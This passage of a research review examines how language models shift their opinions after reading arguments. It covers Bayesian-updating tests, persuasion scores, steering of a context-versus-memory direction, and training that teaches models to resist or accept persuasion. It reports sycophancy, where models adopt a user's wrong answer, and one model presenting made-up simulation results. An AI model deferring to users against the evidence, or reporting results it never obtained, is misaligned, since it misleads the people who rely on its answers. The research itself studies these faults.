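Only the final round tests Bayes' rule, because by then the model has seen the same evidence in both orders. The first-round differences are much larger (GPT-5 convicted in 87.0% of cases in one order and 21.9% in the other when told to follow Bayes' rule), but at that stage the model has read different evidence in each order. Cheng and colleagues also cite the sharp fall in convictions when weak evidence followed strong evidence as a violation, but the rule requires such a fall if the later evidence favours the defendant.

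Asking for a verdict after every round could itself create a primacy effect. If the earlier verdicts stay in the conversation, the model may keep its later verdicts consistent with them. This can't happen when the model gives only one verdict, at the end. MILLSTONE asks for a single verdict and shuffles the arguments, so order effects should mostly average out in its results.

### General violations, with and without reasoning

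Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, began with the more basic question of whether models' probabilities are coherent. If a model gives a film a 30% chance of scoring at least 90 out of 100 but a 35% chance of scoring at least 95, those probabilities contradict each other, and someone could use them to offer the model a set of bets on which it is sure to lose.

When Filbry and colleagues asked related forecasting questions in separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B mostly made such errors in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions came in one conversation, errors fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. In tests that collect the prior, the likelihoods and the posterior separately, as Imran and colleagues did, some of the apparent failure to update may therefore come from models answering inconsistently from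 one conversation to the next.

Filbry and colleagues then tested the updating itself, using invented protein families. The prompt gave the model the prior probability of each of eight families and the exact statistics linking them to experimental results, so the correct posterior could be calculated. Without a reasoning stage, all five models diverged from the correct posterior after a few experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the correct posterior in the simple version of the task. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro interpreted the problem correctly but reported made-up simulation results. When given a Python environment, it ran a real simulation and came close to the right answer.

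They also had models play a guessing game about animals, in which the likelihoods were the model's own judgments of how well each answer fitted each animal. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent over about ten questions.

These results show that failures in models without reasoning don't necessarily carry over to models with it. They are less informative about how models handle arguments, because the hard part there is estimating the likelihoods, which an essay against school uniforms, for example, doesn't provide.

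### New data that displaces the prior

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. The models had to make their own estimates as they chose batches of experiments in areas such as protein design and catalysis, saw the results, and chose again. After each step, a second language model read the reasoning and estimated how likely the first model thought each option was to be part of the best solution.

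Bayes' rule also limits how beliefs change over time, so Akke and colleagues could test for violations without knowing the right likelihoods. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today, so a rational reader's current belief can't predict the direction of the next change. If high estimates tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, the reader is overreacting to new data. If high estimates tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further, the reader's beliefs are entrenched.

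All five models overreacted on every dataset where Akke and colleagues measured beliefs. The largest change came at the first step, which the researchers took as a sign that the first results overwrote most of the prior. They corrected for measurement noise, which can create the same pattern because an estimate that is too high by chance will usually be lower next time.

The models still overreacted when all chemical names and descriptions were removed from the prompt. This left little prior knowledge to overwrite, so the models must have been giving too much weight to the results themselves.

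Another model inferred these beliefs from a reasoning trace, and it could overestimate the influence of the latest results if the trace discusses them at length. However, the beliefs agreed well with the experiments the models then chose.

On other tasks, models show entrenchment, meaning their beliefs drift back toward the prior as they keep reasoning. Akke and colleagues describe a 2025 study by He and colleagues that found this when models forecast real events or reviewed academic papers. In those tasks, the models had a lot of prior knowledge and no stream of new data.

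### How both faults can occur

The small updates in Imran and colleagues' models and the vanishing prior in GPT-4o look contradictory. But they concern different parts of the rule, as a formula that Cheng and colleagues take from the economist David Grether makes clear:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

Bayes' rule is the case in which α and β are both 1. If α is below 1, the reader underweights the prior, and if β is below 1, the reader underweights the evidence. Both can happen at once.

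Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, and a reader who is 96% sure of a claim meets evidence that should divide the odds by 9. Bayes' rule lowers the odds from 24 to about 2.7, a probability of 73%. The formula shrinks the prior odds to 1.4 (24^0.1) and divides them by only 3 (9^0.5), which gives 31%. The reader underweights the evidence but still ends up much less confident than Bayes' rule implies, because the formula also shrinks the prior odds.

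Imran and colleagues' slope mainly measures β, the weight a model gives to the evidence. Neglect of the prior would show up in their data mostly as scatter. The health and lifespan test measures α, the weight given to the prior, because equally balanced facts have a combined likelihood ratio of 1 whatever β is. Taken at face value, GPT-4o's fall from 0.96 to 0.51 implies an α of about 0.01.

The experiments also differ in their models, their evidence and their measure of belief.

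| Experiment | Models | Evidence | Measure of belief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues | Pretrained-only, up to 15 billion parameters | One short statement | Probabilities of words | Updates too small |
| Agarwal and colleagues | GPT-4o | 50 balanced facts | Repeated true/false answers | Prior almost disappeared |
| Akke and colleagues | Five recent models | Experimental results | Reasoning, read by another model | Overreaction, largest at the first step |

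A model could underreact to each argument in a prompt and still change its opinion a lot if the prompt contains many arguments. If β is 0.4, an argument that should double the odds multiplies them by only about 1.3, but ten independent arguments of that strength multiply them by 16.

The results also depend on what researchers ask the model to do. In Atwell and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini's typical gap from its implied posterior rose from 0.20 to 0.42 when it had to predict how often it would say "true" if asked ten times, rather than give a probability. In the first round of the defence order, DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted in 11.6% of cases when Cheng and colleagues told it to follow Bayes' rule, and in 41.2% when they told it to make too much of the evidence.

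Researchers could estimate both α and β for arguments in a single experiment. They would pair claims that a model rates as likely, uncertain and unlikely with evidence of several strengths, and ask for a probability in the same words each time. The spread in final answers between claims given equally strong evidence would show how much weight the model gives its prior, and the spread between strong and weak evidence for the same claim would show how much weight it gives the evidence. Some of the arguments should be ones the model has already listed itself, since those ought to have almost no effect.

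## What produces the shift inside the model and in training

A comparison with Bayes' rule can show that a model's opinion changed too much or too little, but not why it changed. The model may have continued the text in the prompt, inferred who wrote it, weighed it against stored knowledge, or agreed because of a tendency acquired in chat tuning.

Experiments on these processes, both inside models and in training, mostly use facts, exam questions and games. None of the studies below traces an argument about a contested opinion through a model's layers, so they give only indirect evidence of how models incorporate arguments.

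### Four candidate mechanisms

A language model first learns to predict the next token in human writing, where an argument usually ends with the conclusion it supports. After three paragraphs on the merits of school uniforms, "schools should require them" is a likelier next sentence than "schools should not". A model could therefore state an argument's conclusion simply by continuing the text. If so, a model that has only been pretrained should also shift, and bad arguments should shift it almost as much as good ones. The shift should shrink or reverse if the prompt makes a rebuttal the likely continuation, for example by introducing the arguments as an essay that a critic is about to refute.

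To predict text well, a model must also guess who is writing, because a campaigner and a judge would continue the same sentence differently. In an invented example, a text about uniforms comes from either a supporter, who answers "yes" 95% of the time, or an opponent, who does so 5% of the time. If both are equally likely, the model answers "yes" half the time. It then reads arguments that supporters are nine times as likely as opponents to write. The chance that the writer is a supporter rises to 90%, and the share of "yes" answers rises to 86% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05), even though the model has not considered the merits of uniforms.

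If the model infers something about the writer, that inference should also affect its answers to other questions. Arguments for uniforms would shift its answers on school discipline or taxes if the groups that disagree about uniforms also disagree about those topics. In D'Avenia and Basile's experiment, the opening of Donald Trump's Wikipedia article shifted answers across a whole questionnaire in this way, though it didn't argue for anything.

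The effect of a prompt also depends on the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it stored in its weights during training. The more text about a topic the model was trained on, the less a few added sentences should shift its stated opinion. Shifts should therefore be larger on obscure questions than on familiar ones.

Chat tuning could teach a model to agree with users. Developers tune assistants partly on ratings of their answers, and Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which both people and automated raters preferred answers that affirm the user. The model might then take any one-sided prompt as the user's view and agree with it. If so, a chat-tuned model should shift its stated opinions more than its pretrained-only version does, and an argument should shift them more when it comes from the user than when it comes from someone else.

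The mechanisms can operate together, and some evidence fits all of them. Cisneros-Velarde's argument swap is an example, because an unrelated argument is a poor lead-in to the answer, a poor clue to what the writer thinks and poor evidence about the question.

### How far a context moves an answer

The competition between prompt and stored knowledge is the easiest of these processes to measure. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define two scores for it. The persuasion score of a context compares the model's answers after that context with its average answers across all contexts:

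persuasion score = sum over answers of p(answer given context) × log [p(answer given context) / p(answer)]

The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score of all the contexts that could precede it.

Suppose a model says "yes" 70% of the time after arguments for uniforms and 10% of the time after arguments against them. If both kinds of context are equally common, it says "yes" 40% of the time overall. The persuasion scores are then 0.18 for the arguments in favor and 0.23 for the arguments against. The susceptibility score is 0.21, out of a maximum of 0.69 for a yes/no question.

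Neither score measures direction, so a context that moves a model away from the context's conclusion can score as high as one that moves the model toward it. However, susceptibility mostly excludes the general effect of adding text. If every context pushes the model toward "yes" by the same amount, as may have happened with Llama 3.2 in Kaur's experiment, the push becomes part of the average and mostly cancels out.

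*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for the direction of the shift. Its targeted persuasion score measures how far a context moves the model's original answers toward a chosen target. The score uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it has to move. If the target is "every answer on the argued side", the score comes close to measuring argument uptake.

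Du and colleagues applied their scores to six Pythia models, which had only been pretrained and range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The questions covered 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital, with 50 real and 50 invented names for each. The contexts were bare statements, including negated ones and ones that began with "Definitely".

Contexts that mentioned the name in the question were more persuasive than contexts about something else. Depending on the model, this held for 95% to 100% of the kinds of fact when the questions were open, and for 83% to 100% when they were yes/no questions. Adding "definitely" to a statement made it more persuasive mainly for yes/no questions.

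The model's familiarity with a name also mattered, but less. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about real names were significantly less susceptible to the prompt than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and for 61 with yes/no questions. The difference tended to grow with model size. Susceptibility also tended to be lower when a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

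These results support the idea of a competition, but the prediction about familiar topics may not apply to opinions. Training text about France mostly gives the same capital, while text about gun control includes many examples of both answers, so more training on that topic might leave a model evenly split.

The persuasion score was also less reliable for yes/no questions, the format of many opinion experiments. Du and colleagues checked whether contexts whose answer the model repeated scored higher than contexts that left the model's answer unchanged. The first group scored higher for 59% of the kinds of fact with open questions, but for only 34% with yes/no questions. The researchers suspect that word associations interfere, such as a link between "not" in the context and "No" in the answer. A model that relies on such links may not be using what the statement claims.

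### Information that is present and information that has an effect

To study how context changes a model's answer, researchers examine its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as which answer the model favours. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change the hidden states or the weights to test whether this changes the answer.

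In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used both methods on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played games with hidden information, including a version of poker in which they had to infer the other players' cards and a game in which they had to work out an opponent's strategy from past moves. The researchers probed the models' hidden states just before each move and also asked the models directly what they had inferred.

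The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five comparisons. The exception was the comparison involving a secret word in a guessing game, where the researchers couldn't use their usual probe and relied on a cruder method.

A probe can be accurate because it has learned to solve the problem itself. To test for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the raw facts in the prompt. Its accuracy came close to the internal probe's only for the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves. For harder inferences, such as the opponent's type, it stayed near chance. The models had therefore computed these harder inferences internally, although their answers often did not reflect them.

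When the researchers pushed the hidden states toward a particular belief, the models' moves changed only slightly. Yet the models would have received a higher payoff in about 95% of games if they had played the best move given their decoded beliefs.

A model's stated opinion might likewise change while its underlying state stays much the same, or the reverse. This is harder to test for opinions than for poker cards, because a claim like "schools should require uniforms" has no true value on which to train a probe. Researchers could instead train the probe on the opinions a model states on many issues before it reads any arguments, then apply it after the model has read them. If the probe still detected the old opinion while the model stated a new one, the shift would look more like accommodation than a change of view.

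### A switch between prompt and memory

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports an intervention with a much larger effect. Each prompt contains a statement that contradicts a well-known fact ("The capital of France is London"), a question about that fact, and an instruction either to rely on the context or to ignore it. A model scores on a pair of prompts only if it answers London when instructed to rely on the context and Paris when instructed to ignore it.

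The researchers fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to do this well. They then used activation patching, which copies internal activity from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Copying the output of the attention components in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The answer emerged later, around layer 24, which suggests that the model first selects a source and then retrieves the answer from it.

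At layer 16, Minder and colleagues found a single direction in the hidden state that controls the choice. They removed whatever the state contained along this direction and put in a fixed amount:

new state = old state without its part along u + c × u

Here u is the direction and c is the setting. The model follows the prompt when c is 6 and answers from memory when c is −6. Setting c this way, with no written instruction in the prompt, produced the right pair of answers 83% of the time, compared with 95% when the fine-tuned model was given the instruction in words.

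The same direction worked in versions of the model without this fine-tuning. The ordinary chat version scored 73% with steering, well above its score with written instructions. The pretrained-only version scored 0% when the prompt contained only the question, but with ten worked examples added, steering raised its score above both its unsteered score and that of the steered fine-tuned model. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B have similar directions. Because the direction also works in pretrained-only models, chat tuning probably didn't create it.

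The experiment doesn't show that arguments work through this switch. The model had to answer from one source or the other, whereas an opinion that goes from 50% to 70% support combines both. Steering toward the prompt also worked best when the model could copy the answer from it, and an argument for uniforms may never state the answer to the question.

Minder and colleagues use an opinion article to explain why control over context matters. They say a summary should come from the text, while a list of criticisms should draw on what the model knows from elsewhere. They didn't test such articles. An experiment could measure the hidden state's position along the direction after the model reads strong, weak and irrelevant arguments, then hold that position at its baseline value while the model reads the strong ones. If the model's opinion no longer shifted, the direction would be part of the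 mechanism.

### Evidence that adds up

Opinion experiments often contain several arguments, so their combined effect matters. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats examples in a prompt and changes to the hidden state as two ways of altering the same belief. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probability of a response followed an S-shaped curve as the number of examples, N, increased. The log-odds rose linearly with N^(1−a), where a is fitted to the data. If a were 0.5, 100 examples would move the log-odds ten times as far as one.

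Steering shifted the curve, so the model needed more or fewer examples to reach the same point. The fitted formula also predicted the results for steering strengths left out of the fit.

If arguments behaved like examples, the first few would matter most, and ten would have much less than ten times the effect of one. The S shape would also explain why the same arguments reverse a model's answer on one issue and barely change it on another. A given shift in log-odds changes the probability most when the model is near an even split. But whether arguments behave this way needs to be tested separately, because an argument gives the model a reason for an answer rather than showing it what kind of answer to give, as an example does.

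### Where a user's opinion takes hold

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) traced the effect of a user's bare opinion through the models' layers. They gave seven models exam questions with a statement such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong answer. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

Wang and colleagues looked for the layers where a user's opinion changed the model's answer. They used the "logit lens", which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer there. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer stood out in the first ten layers. Results for prompts with and without the user's opinion diverged around layers 16 to 19, with the model coming to prefer the user's answer when the opinion was included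 and the correct answer when it wasn't. With the opinion included, the model never seemed to favor the correct answer first and then switch, as one might expect if it were knowingly deferring to the user.

Like a probe, the logit lens shows when information appears but not what produces it, so Wang and colleagues swapped hidden states between runs with and without the user's opinion. Inserting the state from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. They conclude that the late layers cause sycophancy.

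Swapping internal states between runs is weak evidence about what causes the shift, because the researchers made the swap at layer 32 of 32 in Llama and layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. By then a model has nearly finished computing its answer, so swapping the states mostly swaps the answers. A swap around layer 16, where the runs begin to diverge, would be better evidence about the cause.

### Removing the weights behind deference

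Shapira and colleagues intervened on the weights of the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each weight, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's loss on a response, a measure of how unlikely the response is:

predicted change in loss = −weight × (rate at which the loss changes with that weight)

They averaged this over 512 examples in which the model had given in to the user, to find weights whose removal should make deference less likely. After excluding weights that also mattered for neutral questions and ordinary instructions, they set the top 1,000 of the rest, about one in ten million, to zero.

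The models then deferred to users less often, including on new questions and in wordings that played no part in choosing the weights. Their scores on general tests changed little. But they also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, even when the model was wrong and the source was right. They could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so they hadn't lost all ability to use a prompt.

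The researchers chose weights again, using claims from reliable sources instead of user opinions. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before, whereas two random selections from billions of weights would share almost none. But when the team repeated the original selection with new samples of user opinions, 70% to 85% of the weights matched. Deference to users and trust in sources therefore rely on some of the same weights, and each also seems to rely on some of its own.

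This may not extend to opinions. Shapira and colleagues also studied excessive praise for a user's work and excessive support for a user's personal or moral judgments, and found no consistent sign that these depend on the same weights. A question about school uniforms is arguably more like a moral judgment than an exam question.

### Before and after chat tuning

The most direct way to test whether a habit was learned in chat tuning would be to give one model the same arguments before and after tuning. Several results show that a model doesn't need tuning to use what it reads. Imran and colleagues found that pretrained-only models mostly moved in the direction their own likelihoods implied. In the games, Sobotka and colleagues saw broadly similar behaviour in the pretrained-only versions of their models.

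Wang and colleagues' appendix has figures for both kinds of model, though not for matched pairs. The table gives the share of answers that matched the prompt's wrong opinion, which came from an expert user, or from a third person who was either an expert or a beginner.

| Model | Expert user | Expert third party | Beginner third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (chat-tuned) | 39.5% | 34.1% | 23.5% |
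| Llama 3.1 8B (chat-tuned) | 45.8% | 35.3% | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B (chat-tuned) | 61.9% | 45.5% | 39.5% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B (chat-tuned) | 77.8% | 60.6% | 51.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B (pretrained-only) | 58.5% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| OPT 6.7B (pretrained-only) | 64.3% | 42.7% | 43.1% |
| Falcon 7B (pretrained-only) | 88.1% | 70.6% | 77.0% |

All three pretrained-only models adopted the expert user's wrong answer more than half the time. They probably would have answered fewer questions correctly even without seeing the user's answer, and they may have been repeating an answer letter from the prompt. Still, a model can follow a user's opinion without any training to please people.

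Models follow the user's own view more often than a third party's even before chat tuning. The gap was 11 to 22 points in pretrained-only models and 5 to 17 points in chat-tuned models. Text prediction may explain this, because someone who writes "I believe the answer is B" will probably go on to answer B, whereas someone who reports what another person believes may disagree.

The two kinds of model differ most in the last two columns. Chat-tuned models followed a third party 6 to 11 points more often when that person was an expert. Pretrained-only models ranged from following the expert 2 points more often to 6 points less often. Tuning may therefore teach models to consider a source's credibility, but the chat-tuned models here are also newer and better at the exam questions, which could produce the same pattern.

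These figures conflict with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models don't encode expertise. They concluded this because users' descriptions of their own expertise had little effect on the answers, and because hidden states overlapped in a two-dimensional plot. Such a plot can miss information that a probe would find, and the third-party results suggest that the hidden states did contain some information about expertise.

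Tuning can change how strongly a model agrees with its users. Wang and colleagues cite a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 after widespread criticism that it mirrored users' sentiments without questioning them.

It is harder to say whether a tuned model agrees in order to win approval. When Shapira and colleagues made a private grader the only audience, the models' deference to the user hardly changed. They checked that the models distinguished between the audiences, partly with a separate task in which the better choice depended on who would see the reply.

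Deference did not change with the audience, which is evidence against the explanation that the model works out how to please its reader in each answer. It is weaker evidence against a learned habit of agreeing, because a model rewarded for agreement often enough in training could agree automatically, regardless of audience. Comparing checkpoints from before and after training on human ratings, with the same arguments and questions, would distinguish the two explanations better than changing the audience does.

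### Training a model to accept and resist persuasion

If a habit comes from training, different training should change it. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal tried to teach models both to resist bad persuasion and to accept good persuasion.

The researchers generated their training data by having two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, argue about trivia questions. Both models first answered independently. They then took turns, one trying to persuade through logic, emotion or credibility and the other replying in an accepting or resistant way. The researchers kept every version of the reply at each turn, which produced a tree of possible conversations up to four turns long.

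Each reply received a score:

score = 1 if its answer is correct (otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies that follow directly from it

A correct reply with three follow-ups, two of which are correct and end the conversation, scores 3. A reply can therefore earn points for leading to the right answer even if it doesn't contain that answer. The researchers compared alternative replies at the same point in the conversation and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred if the two disagreed.

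After some ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies, they trained the models with direct preference optimization, which minimises

loss = −log σ(k × [log (p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log (p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, p₀ is the probability from a fixed reference model, k is a constant, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model being trained raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected reply, relative to the reference model.

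Some models were trained only on examples of resisting persuasion, some only on examples of accepting it, and some on an equal mix. Half of the test conversations contained attempts to talk the model out of a correct answer, and half contained attempts to correct a wrong one. The table shows how often the models ended up with the right answer.

| Model and training | Pushed toward a wrong answer | Offered a correction | Overall |
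|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no extra training | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Models trained only on examples of resisting persuasion lost nearly all of their ability to accept a correction, probably because a model can get every such example right by always disagreeing. In a set balanced between resisting and accepting, always disagreeing is wrong half the time, so the model has to distinguish good corrections from bad ones.

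The larger model didn't become better at resisting in this test, and in some training runs it learned to refuse to answer. Accept-only training was also less effective than the paper suggests, because it improved acceptance of corrections only in the 70B model, one of the three tested.

A test that rewards only resistance would have hidden much of this damage, because the resist-only model was the best at rejecting misinformation. When an opponent argued for a false claim, the 70B model adopted it 60.8% of the time before the extra training, 22.7% after balanced training and 15.1% after resist-only training. A simple challenge ("I don't think so. Are you sure?") lowered the original 70B model's accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%. The balanced model's accuracy stayed at about 73%. The resist-only model's accuracy also held steady, but it was only about 44% before the challenge.

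Balanced training also made the results of discussions between models depend less on which model answered first. When the original 70B model discussed trivia questions with an 8B model, their average accuracy afterwards was about 75% if the 8B model answered first and 69% if the 70B model did. The model that answered first was also the first to read the other's answer, and so the first to switch to it. With the balanced 70B model, the figures were 75% and 73%.

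#### What the balanced model learned

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then asked what determines whether the balanced 8B model changes its answer. A regression predicted its decisions with 96% accuracy. The only statistically significant features were the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. Their weights were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the prediction depended on the ratio between the two probabilities. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference.

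This looks like a sensible rule, since the model switches when the alternative seems more plausible. But the finding is more informative if the probabilities were measured before the model read the opposing case. Probabilities measured afterwards would already include the argument's effect and would largely duplicate the decision.

The method is hard to apply to contested opinions because scoring each reply requires a correct answer, and a question such as whether schools should require uniforms has none. A model that learned to pick whatever it already finds more plausible might also defend its baseline opinion against good arguments. One alternative is to reward a model for moving further after strong arguments than after weak ones, equally for both sides of each issue. Another is to train it on answers that fit Bayes' rule, as Atwell and colleagues did. This doesn't require an answer key,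 but the claim must be either true or false.

The conflict between resisting and accepting persists in newer models. Shapira and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 and Claude models instructions meant to reduce sycophancy. When these instructions lowered agreement with the user, they tended to lower agreement with reliable sources too, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.90 in two smaller open models, where the researchers also steered the hidden states. They conclude that separating the two effects will probably take targeted training, but they did not test balanced training on these models.
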